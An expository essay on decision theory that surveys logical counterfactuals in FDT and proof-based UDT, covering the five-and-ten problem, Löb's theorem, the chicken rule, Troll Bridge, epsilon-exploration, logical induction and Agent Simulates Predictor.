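Yet some logical counterfactuals seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think it is false. "If P were equal to NP, encryption on the internet would fail" seems correct, and would still seem correct if someone proved that P and NP differ.

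Some philosophers allow for this by adding impossible worlds, in which logical falsehoods can be true, and looking for the most similar one. But if an impossible world obeys all the usual rules of logic, a single contradiction makes everything true there. If it doesn't, someone has to choose which rules and facts to keep. For example, it is not obvious whether 6288 + 1049 is 7338 in the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is 7337. MacAskill says he ends up imagining a world without atoms or anything of value, which is not what FDT needs. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* speculates that one might test FDT's hypothetical worlds for consistency, but concedes that FDT has no axiomatic formal system yet.

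Schwarz has two further worries. The first is that an agent who supposes a false output gives it probability 1 while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which rule it out. Her certainty in the axioms requires her to give that output probability 0, so her numbers no longer form a probability distribution. Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares claim as a foundation for FDT, requires a probability distribution. The second worry is that the supposition leaves open what FDT returns in other problems. If those outputs change too, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

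Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. An FDT agent needs to reason this way only to work out how predictions of her would change if her decision procedure returned a different output.

The comparison is reasonable while the agent is still working out what she will do, because she is then uncertain about a piece of mathematics. Demski points to logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. This answers part of Schwarz's worry about probability. But Demski concedes that researchers have so far used it only to define a kind of conditional probability given the procedure's output, which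 is closer to EDT. It also doesn't explain why the agent should keep the correlation between the forecast and her output but drop the correlation between the lesion and her output.

### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is contingent because some possible agents choose A. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to decide what else to change.

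Suppose the agent treats the claim as something she has learned. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she is a one-boxer makes a full box likely, so she takes one box. But in the smoking problem, learning that she is the kind of agent who smokes makes the lesion likely, so she refrains, as under EDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes this argument about learning what one's algorithm returns. It also considers counting only what the agent learns about other algorithms, which would exclude lesions but not an algorithm that checks for the lesion and then damages her health. In that case, she would still refrain from smoking.

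She could instead suppose a change in her disposition and only in what it causes. The predictor examined her, so a different disposition would have led to a different forecast, and she takes one box. Her disposition doesn't cause the lesion, so she smokes. FDT's supporters want these answers, and the change she supposes is possible. But she has to suppose a date for the change, as with the engineer who replaces a program, because if her disposition changes only after the forecast, she takes both boxes. The approach also fails for two identical programs that play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Changing one program's disposition would not change the other's, so each defects unless it supposes a change in something earlier that shaped both.

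Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant of FDT, in which the agent imagines that she uses a different decision function. They argue that the predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, so she would have to imagine every predictor of that function acting as if it behaved like the substitute. This brings back the impossible supposition. The argument works well when the predictor is a distant copy that computes the function for itself, but it is weaker when the predictor examined her in person, because if she had used a different function, the predictor would have examined a different agent.

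An agent who knows her own source code must also give up that knowledge when she considers acting differently. Taylor accepts this in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. Suppose a robot reads that its code is "A" and does X. Taylor argues that if it had done Y instead, its code would have been different, say "B", and it would have read "B". The hypothetical world is then consistent, though it differs from ours in whatever led the programmers to write different code.

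A commenter objects that such worlds may differ too much from the real one to guide a choice. Suppose a robot has learned that going left always pays 10 and going right pays 5. A robot whose code makes it go right despite this experience may be most likely to exist in a world where going right pays 100. The real robot would then go right and get 5. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to imagine a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option. She expects the approach to have a lot in common with EDT and says it is not yet worked out.

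Her other alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the agent doesn't know what she will do, she can ask what follows logically from assuming she takes each action. Once she knows, every statement follows logically from assuming she takes an action she won't take, so people with different knowledge can disagree about whether the same choice was good.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong proposes that the agent forget part of what she knows. The agent looks for a function f′ that resembles f but returns c, and puts it in place of f everywhere, including in the predictor's model. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million can't consistently suppose that she takes both boxes. If she forgets what she sees and what she will choose, two consistent possibilities remain.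 In one she takes one box and gets 1,000,000, and in the other she takes both, finds the million missing and gets 1,000.

The answer can depend on how much she forgets. Suppose that after taking one box she may choose between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, and after taking both she may choose between nothing and 10 million. If she remembers that she maximises utility, taking one box leads to a total of 1,002,000 and taking both leads to 10,001,000. If she forgets this as well, taking both could lead to 1,000 or to 10,001,000, and neither option has a definite value. Leong proposes evaluating a policy that covers all three choices at once. But the proposal doesn't specify in which respects f′ must resemble f, so the agent still needs a rule for what to hold fixed.

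### Disputes about the recommendations

Critics also reject what FDT recommends when the dependence is clear. In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box because the simulation chose the right box. Under FDT she should take the left box, because if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and there would be no bomb.

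MacAskill argues that an agent who is certain what each option will lead to should take the best one. Demski compares this complaint to that of a gambler who accepts excellent odds and then loses. Before the prediction, being disposed to go left is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. But the agent already sees the bomb, so the dispute is more about how she should treat her observations than about logical dependence. She could suppose a change in her procedure's output and still take account of the bomb, in which case she would go right.

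Schwarz tests the dependence itself with an example. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so under FDT he should have children, although his choice can't affect his own birth. A commenter objects that the story would involve an endless regress if every ancestor had certainly reasoned this way. Schwarz answers that he meant the link to the father to be only probable. The commenter adds that FDT would still make the man more likely to exist, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. They disagree partly about whether a man who already exists should count his existence as a benefit of his choice.

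Schwarz would rather get the benefits of cooperation by changing what an agent wants. Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma above values her copy's utility as much as her own. Cooperating is then worth 4 to her and defecting 3 if the copy cooperates, and 3 and 2 respectively if it defects. A CDT agent with these preferences cooperates without using logical counterfactuals, though she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

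In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog claimed that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, and argued that agents who follow it would do badly in a world that punished them for it. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one can invent such a world for any decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, described the debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions and proposed treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment.

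## Deriving the consequences of actions by formal proof

FDT needs a graph of everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Formal proof offers a way to avoid needing one. Suppose the world is a program U() that computes the agent's utility, and the agent is a program A() that computes its action. If A() has the source code of both, it can search for proofs of statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u" and take the action with the highest u. Under this approach, a ↪ o means that o provably follows from the agent taking a.

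The idea grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single action, but each example below involves only one action, so the difference doesn't matter here.

### Finding the agent by proof

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) writes Newcomb's problem as a short program in which action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both.

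1. Put 1,000 in the transparent box.
2. Run A(). If the result is 1, put 1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave it empty.
3. Run A() again. If the result is 1, return the contents of the opaque box. Otherwise return the contents of both.

The first run of A() is the forecast and the second is the choice. Anyone can derive "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000" from these three lines without examining the code of A(). The forecast varies with the choice because both lines contain A(), so nobody has to draw an arrow between the forecast and the choice.

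The predictor might instead use a program that looks quite different from A() but provably gives the same output. The proof then needs extra steps to show this, but the agent's method stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a major advantage over graphs, since proving an action's consequences also identifies every copy and variant of the agent.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs if we encode the programs as numbers. A() can also contain a full description of itself using a standard programming technique called quining.

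### Proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein give the following algorithm, which they call proof-based UDT:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Start with the best outcome o. For each action a in turn, check whether PA proves "A() = a implies U() = o". If it does, return a and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next outcome and check all the actions again.
4. If the list runs out, return the alphabetically first action.

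Soares and Fallenstein apply the algorithm to the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. It first looks for an action that leads to 3. Neither cooperating nor defecting does, because the copy always makes the same choice. The algorithm then looks for an action that leads to 2, finds a proof that cooperating does, and returns "cooperate". It does not consider a case in which the two copies act differently.

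No real computer can run this algorithm, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. That requires a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical method.

A proof that an action increases the utility function may not exist. In a random world, an action may not lead to any one outcome for certain. Peano arithmetic (PA) may also be too weak if other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

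### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can also go wrong in a very easy decision. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about money. U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent this program:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
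2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise return 10.

One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the 10 dollars. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", then PA proves P. With □P for "PA proves P", this is

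□(□P → P) → □P

Löb showed that PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that PA can already prove. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless to accept for any P. When P is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to "PA never proves 0 = 1". PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

For the two bills, let P be "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0".

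1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent eventually finds a proof of P. In this proof x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an implication whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true if PA proves it. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove "□P implies P".
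6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a belief that an action would turn out badly, where the belief holds only because the agent does not take that action.

### Why correct logic gives the wrong answer

The agent's reasoning is logically valid. The problem comes from material implication, the "implies" of ordinary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Because the agent takes the 5 dollars, "A() = 10" is false, which makes "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" true, along with "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" and "A() = 10 implies U() = 1,000,000". Only the first describes what the 10-dollar bill is worth. Slepnev remarks that in a deterministic universe it is equally true that a different choice would have made Santa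 appear.

More time to think doesn't help, because a longer search is only more likely to find the spurious proof. The agent also doesn't learn from experience that it was wrong, since it never takes the 10 dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who knows she will take the 10 dollars. If she imagines taking the 5, she may think, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is absurd but harmless because it concerns the worse option, whereas the program makes an equally absurd prediction about the better one.

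Uncertainty often doesn't solve this problem, though a common suggestion is that a real machine can never be sure what it will do because its hardware might fail. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it faces the problem above, and in the remaining 5% of cases taking the 10-dollar bill is certain to bring it 10. In the first case, the spurious proof still gives 5 for taking the 5 dollars and 0 for taking the 10. Taking the 10 dollars then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, against 5 for taking the 5 dollars. The agent takes the 5, which again makes the spurious implication true.

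Uncertainty can also make the agent consider the wrong possibility, as in the cosmic-ray example, where it associated the better choice with a hospital bill. The discussion below Slepnev's post raised a further difficulty for agents with copies. Suppose two copies would normally defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and each has a small, independent chance of a fault. If one copy supposes that it cooperates, it has to suppose a fault in its own machine, but the other copy almost certainly still defects. Cooperating then seems to be worth about 0 and defecting about 1. The method gives the right answer only if the copies fail together, which is not very realistic.

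### The order of the search

In the five-and-ten problem, finding a proof can only make the agent take the 5 dollars. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions lead to, then takes the action with the better outcome. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 dollars, because the true values follow almost immediately from the code of U().

But spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose we replace U() with a much more complicated program that provably does the same thing. A genuine proof now has to work through the complications, while a spurious one can bypass them, so the agent is likely to find the spurious one first. An earlier version of proof-based UDT limited proof length instead. Slepnev objects that the limit is a "magic constant" that the world program doesn't determine.

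Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analysed an agent that has a halting oracle and knows the order of its own search. For each action, the agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA can prove follows from that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

Suppose the agent tries the value 5 first for the 5-dollar bill and the value 0 first for the 10-dollar bill. If PA proves that the agent won't take the 10 dollars, then PA proves every implication that starts with "A() = 10", including the one that gives a utility of 0. The agent then records 5 and 0 and takes the 5 dollars. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the 10 dollars, the agent doesn't take them, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove that it won't. If the agent tries the value 10 first for the 10-dollar bill, the argument fails and the agent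 takes the 10 dollars.

Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true utility of each action and the first utility tried for it. He also proved that agents of this type are guaranteed the best result, whatever the true utilities are, if and only if they start with the highest possible utility for every action.

### Taking any action one provably won't take

Starting with the highest utility works because, if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest possible utility for that action and might well take it, contradicting the proof. Slepnev's collaborator Vladimir Nesov had already suggested an explicit rule with this effect, known as the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent evaluates anything, it checks whether PA proves "A() ≠ a" for any action a, and if so, it takes that action immediately.

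If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent never acts on the rule. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take a, the agent would take a, and PA would have proved something false. So PA can't prove that the agent won't take a, which means it can't prove a statement of the form "if the agent takes a, then ..." merely by disproving the "if" part.

With the rule, the argument about the two bills fails at step 2. PA can prove from the code of U() that A() = 10 implies U() = 10. If PA also proved that A() = 10 implies U() = 0, it would prove that A() ≠ 10, and the rule would make the agent take the 10 dollars. A proof of P would therefore make P false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

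Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. PA proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000. If it also proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 42, it would prove that A() ≠ 1, and the agent would respond by returning 1. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent finds only the true values, 1,000,000 and 1,000, and takes one box.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to an agent that uses probabilities. Such an agent could take any action it assigns probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitely small value.

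### A program that always answers "Low"

The same reasoning explains why proof-based UDT works when it evaluates itself. Suppose PA proved that the algorithm would not return some action a. Then PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, because anything follows from a false supposition. The algorithm checks the best outcome first, so it would return either a or another action that provably leads to that outcome. Returning a would contradict the proof. If it returns another action, that action really does lead to the best outcome, so the spurious implication does no harm. The algorithm therefore gets the best outcome that any action provably leads to.

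This protection doesn't extend to other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider three actions, High, Med and Low, which lead to utilities of 3, 2 and 1. They ask the algorithm for the best action available to a program that always outputs "Low". PA easily proves that this program doesn't output "Med", so it proves that outputting "Med" leads to a utility of 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it returns Med, although Med leads to a utility of only 2.

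This program may have only one option, as Schwarz's test implies, and so no real choice to get wrong. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same issue when they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. But if "Low" is the program's only option, a general definition of the best action should return "Low", whereas proof-based UDT returns "Med". Proof-based UDT succeeds when applied to itself because it can act against proofs about its own behaviour, not because it correctly describes what would happen if a program did something else.

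### A better predictor that earns less

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game by Slepnev in which every proof is genuine and the result still seems wrong. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, but the human can't simulate the agent.

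The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does foresee it, and can prove that writing 1 earns it 1 dollar, writing 0 earns it nothing, and writing more than 1 takes the total above 10. It writes 1, so the human gets 9 dollars and the agent gets 1.

The agent's calculation is correct, because no other number would earn it more given that the human writes 9. But the human wrote 9 only because he expected a UDT agent to give way. If he had expected his opponent to insist on 5, he would have done best to write 5, and both would have got 5 dollars. The agent's proofs don't include this connection, because the human reasons from a general idea of UDT and never runs A(). His number therefore stays the same whichever output the agent considers. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater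 predictive power can harm an agent.

### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before they play the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if PA proves that the other cooperates, and otherwise defects. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If PA proves P, it also proves that each program cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. Both programs cooperate and get 2 each, whereas they would get 1 each if both defected.

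Such programs are modal agents, whose rules can be written in provability logic, a branch of modal logic in which □ means "it is provable that". Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2014 paper by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues on cooperation through Löb's theorem as evidence that something like recognising another copy of an algorithm is possible in restricted settings. The 2015 tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* connects these agents with proof-based UDT.

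The argument works for any two programs that follow the rule, even if their code differs. The rule is also safe if PA is sound. Against a program that always defects, there is no proof of cooperation, so the modal agent defects and gets 1. It misses the best payoff against a program that always cooperates, because it cooperates too and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting.

However, cooperation depends on which proof the programs search for. Suppose each program defects if PA proves that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with "both programs defect" as P, shows that both defect. A comment below Slepnev's post objects that such solutions work only because they favour one outcome from the start. According to the comment, the game between identical programs with identical payoffs is trivial for an agent with a halting oracle, but for games with unequal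 payoffs "we have no foothold at all".

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof about the two bills, but Löb's theorem can mislead an agent in other ways. *Troll Bridge* presents one such problem and credits its mathematics to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version with pure logic, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent. Crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is inconsistent, and not crossing is worth 0.

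In a simple version, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10. PA can then carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves "crossing implies −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves "crossing implies 10". The two proofs together show that the agent does not cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this as well, by checking the proof that made it cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
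4. The troll blows up the bridge, so crossing is worth −10.
5. If PA proves "crossing implies −10", then crossing does imply −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "crossing implies −10".

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This is understandable, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, which is strange because it could cross safely if PA is consistent. It reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

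A commenter thinks the reasoning is sane, because if the agent crossed, it would have to have proved that PA is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads before she can tell that only a fool would play it. If she assumes that she must have gone mad to play it, she may reject a good move merely because she isn't going to make it.

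The mistake is clearer when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it gives probability 0 to anything it can refute, and follows a version of the chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion.

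The agent refuses to cross even if an explosion lowers its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raises it by 10. With those payoffs, crossing is the better choice unless the probability of an explosion is above 99.99999%. The agent still refuses because the proof has already set that probability to 1. *Troll Bridge* also reports, without giving the proof, that an agent that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the argument.

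The problem resembles the smoking lesion. An inconsistency in the agent's logic would make it cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent. On this interpretation, proof-based decision theory is a form of EDT, since the agent adds "I take this action" to what it knows and derives what follows. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the agent already knows its own source code.

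### Separating an action from the reasons for it

These failures suggest that the agent needs a way to tell a serious hypothetical from a spurious one. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might distinguish them. If "a implies o" has a short proof and "a implies not-o" has only much longer ones, or none, then o would be the real consequence of a.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with a problem like Troll Bridge. Action 1 is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2 is worth 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, of length at most n, that action 1 is worth 10. By an argument like the one for Troll Bridge, PA proves that action 1 implies 0, and the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that action 1 implies 10 must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent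 would find it and take action 1. The conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would lead to 0, although intuitively it would lead to 10.

The post attributes the error to a step that reasons backwards from the agent's action to the proof search that caused it. That step is logically valid, but it doesn't belong in a hypothetical about the action's effects. Pearl's do-operator removes this kind of link by deleting the causal arrows into the action. Logic does not yet have a good equivalent. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) develops formal rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions, but its subject is counterfactual inference in general, not programs that reason about their own output.

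One could also replace A() with other programs and prove what U() returns for each, which avoids supposing anything false about A(). Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct values in his model, where the world program takes the agent as an input. He doesn't adopt it, because he wants to understand agents that can work out for themselves where their copies are. Substituting another program requires knowing in advance every place where A() occurs, which the proofs were supposed to establish.

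Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, proposes a different solution, based on his Dutch book argument against agents whose causal and conditional expectations differ. He concludes that the two expectations should agree in real situations. But the agent doesn't have to calculate one from the other, so they can still differ inside a hypothetical.

Suppose both expectations for crossing the bridge are 10. The argument about the bridge begins by assuming there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. This assumption lowers the conditional expectation to −10, but the other can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because it expects a good result, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and crossing is worth 10. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without the theorem, we have no reason to expect such a proof, and the conditional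 expectation can stay at 10 too.

One objection is that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish anyone who decides differently from EDT. EDT agents don't cross either, so clearly nobody should cross, and the problem would no longer be a dilemma.

The main weakness is that Demski has not constructed such a theory. If the rules for causal expectations are too loose, they permit two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and expose the agent to Demski's own Dutch book. If they are so strict that the agent must accept whatever it can prove about an action, the argument about the bridge applies again. He hopes that suitable rules would let the two expectations converge as the agent learns, without forcing them to be equal at all times.

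## Learning the consequences of actions from experience

People usually learn what their actions lead to by trying them and remembering what happened, not by proving it. An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times could do the same, estimating the value of an action from the occasions on which it took that action. Its designers might then not need to define the decision hypothetical at all. But the agent would have no record of actions it never takes, so a spurious belief such as "the 10-dollar bill is worth nothing" could last forever.

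### Occasional random actions

A common remedy is to make the agent act at random a small fraction ε of the time, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. Suppose an agent chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill every day, and on 1% of days it picks at random. It takes each bill with probability at least 0.005, so it never has to divide by zero to find a conditional probability. Even if it starts out sure that the 10-dollar bill is worth nothing, it will pick that bill about five times in 1,000 days and find out otherwise. A random choice also needn't have side effects, unlike the accident in the cosmic-ray example, which made the agent act differently but also brought a hospital bill.

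The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that it explored every hundredth day, it could learn that the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars on those days and still believe that it is worth nothing on the others. On ordinary days it would also be certain of its choice, so the probability of the other action would again be zero. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule like the chicken rule, under which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do.

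Exploration can be very harmful. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent that tries everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. Lowering the exploration rate ε only delays this.

### The security guard

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from harmless exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. All agents in this world sometimes explore, so the interviewer may not be able to predict a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly.

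Suppose the job pays 1,000 and a theft brings in another 100. The agent gets 1,100 on the rare occasions when she steals at random and 1,000 otherwise, so her records show that stealing is better by 100. But if she adopts stealing as her normal behaviour, the interviewer will notice and she will get nothing. Her records are accurate, but they cover only unpredictable thefts, and she is deciding whether to steal predictably.

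In the exam example, randomly assigning students to study would show whether studying helps, because a random assignment has nothing to do with temperament. Exploration similarly breaks the link between an action and whatever usually leads to it, so it tends to measure the action's causal effect, which is what CDT uses. In a Newcomblike problem, though, the outcome may depend on that link.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

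A deterministic agent also needs a way to be uncertain about its own output, even though that output is a mathematical fact. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can't be less probable than something it follows from. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

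The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) cites Eells's objection that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement. A bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can run a Dutch book against her.

Logical induction weakens the requirement. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day:

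1. Each mathematical statement has a share, which is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 0.3 on that day.
2. A slow theorem prover publishes more proofs every day.
3. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. The criterion covers every strategy that a program can work out reasonably fast, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
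4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.
5. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the market charged 30 cents every day for shares in statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader could sell one share a day and would have to pay out a dollar on about one share in ten. It would gain 20 cents a day on average, so its profits would grow without limit. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents if no fast method predicts the digits.

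Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such a market. For any trader, there are prices at which it won't trade, so the program combines more and more traders into one large trader and finds such prices for it. They also proved that the price of every statement converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they give a statement probability 0 or 1 only if the theorem prover's axioms refute or prove it. The market also learns to predict its own prices accurately without paradoxes of self-reference.

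Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that most of these guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that the program wastes computing resources. They also note that it is not a method for making decisions.

### A decision rule built on the market

The obvious way to turn a logical inductor into a decision procedure is to have the agent look up, on day n, the market's expected utility given each action and take the action with the highest. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) with a logical inductor supplying the probabilities.

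*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this rule can fail when the agent chooses between the two bills. The market refunds a conditional bet if its condition turns out false. Suppose a trader that starts with most of the market's money bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5-dollar bill, and 0 if it takes the 10-dollar bill. The agent sees these prices and takes the 5-dollar bill. The trader's first bet was accurate and its second is refunded, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Other traders may know that the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars, but they have too little money to move the price, and they never profit from being right because the market refunds their bets too.

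The market still meets the criterion, because the criterion doesn't constrain bets on things that never happen. One commenter asks whether a single rich trader is a realistic worry, and the reply is that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers have to consider the worst case. According to another exchange below the post, a market that immediately accepts everything already proved would handle the two bills correctly. But the rule is meant for harder problems, where the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to generalise from experience.

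Exploration solves the problem of the two bills. If the agent occasionally takes each action at random, the rich trader loses money whenever the agent picks the 10 dollars, and eventually runs out. The agent then takes the 10 dollars on all but a fraction ε of days.

*Two Major Obstacles* then adds a large reward for being predicted to take the 5 dollars, where the predictor has the same probabilities as the agent. Suppose the reward is 100q dollars, where q is the market's probability that the agent takes the 5. Taking the 5 dollars yields 5 + 100q, and taking the 10 yields 10 + 100q. The market has no information about whether the agent is about to explore, so q is the same whichever bill the agent picks at random. The agent therefore learns from experience that taking the 10 dollars is always better by 5.

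The agent settles on the 10 dollars. If it explores on 1% of days and picks each bill equally often when it does, q falls to 0.005 and the agent gets about 10.50 dollars a day. An agent that settled on the 5 dollars would get about 104.50. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent does not predict a random defection, so the agent gets a higher payoff from it and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, but the agent does not connect this with its own choices.

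Agents other than logical inductors also have this weakness. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that James Bell and colleagues proved a similar result in 2021 about machine-learning agents that estimate each action's value from past rewards. If rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions, such agents can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never settle on the best one.

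### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can do even worse if it is more powerful than the predictor. Slepnev described this problem in 2011, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists many later discussions of it. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has limited time to reason about the agent, while the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation before choosing.

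Suppose the agent does this and finds that the forecast is "one box". It can then get 1,000,000 by taking one box or 1,001,000 by taking both. If the forecast is "both boxes", it can get nothing by taking one box or 1,000 by taking both. Taking both is better by 1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out in general terms that an agent of this kind will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 1,000. A simpler agent that couldn't calculate the forecast, and always took one box, would get 1,000,000.

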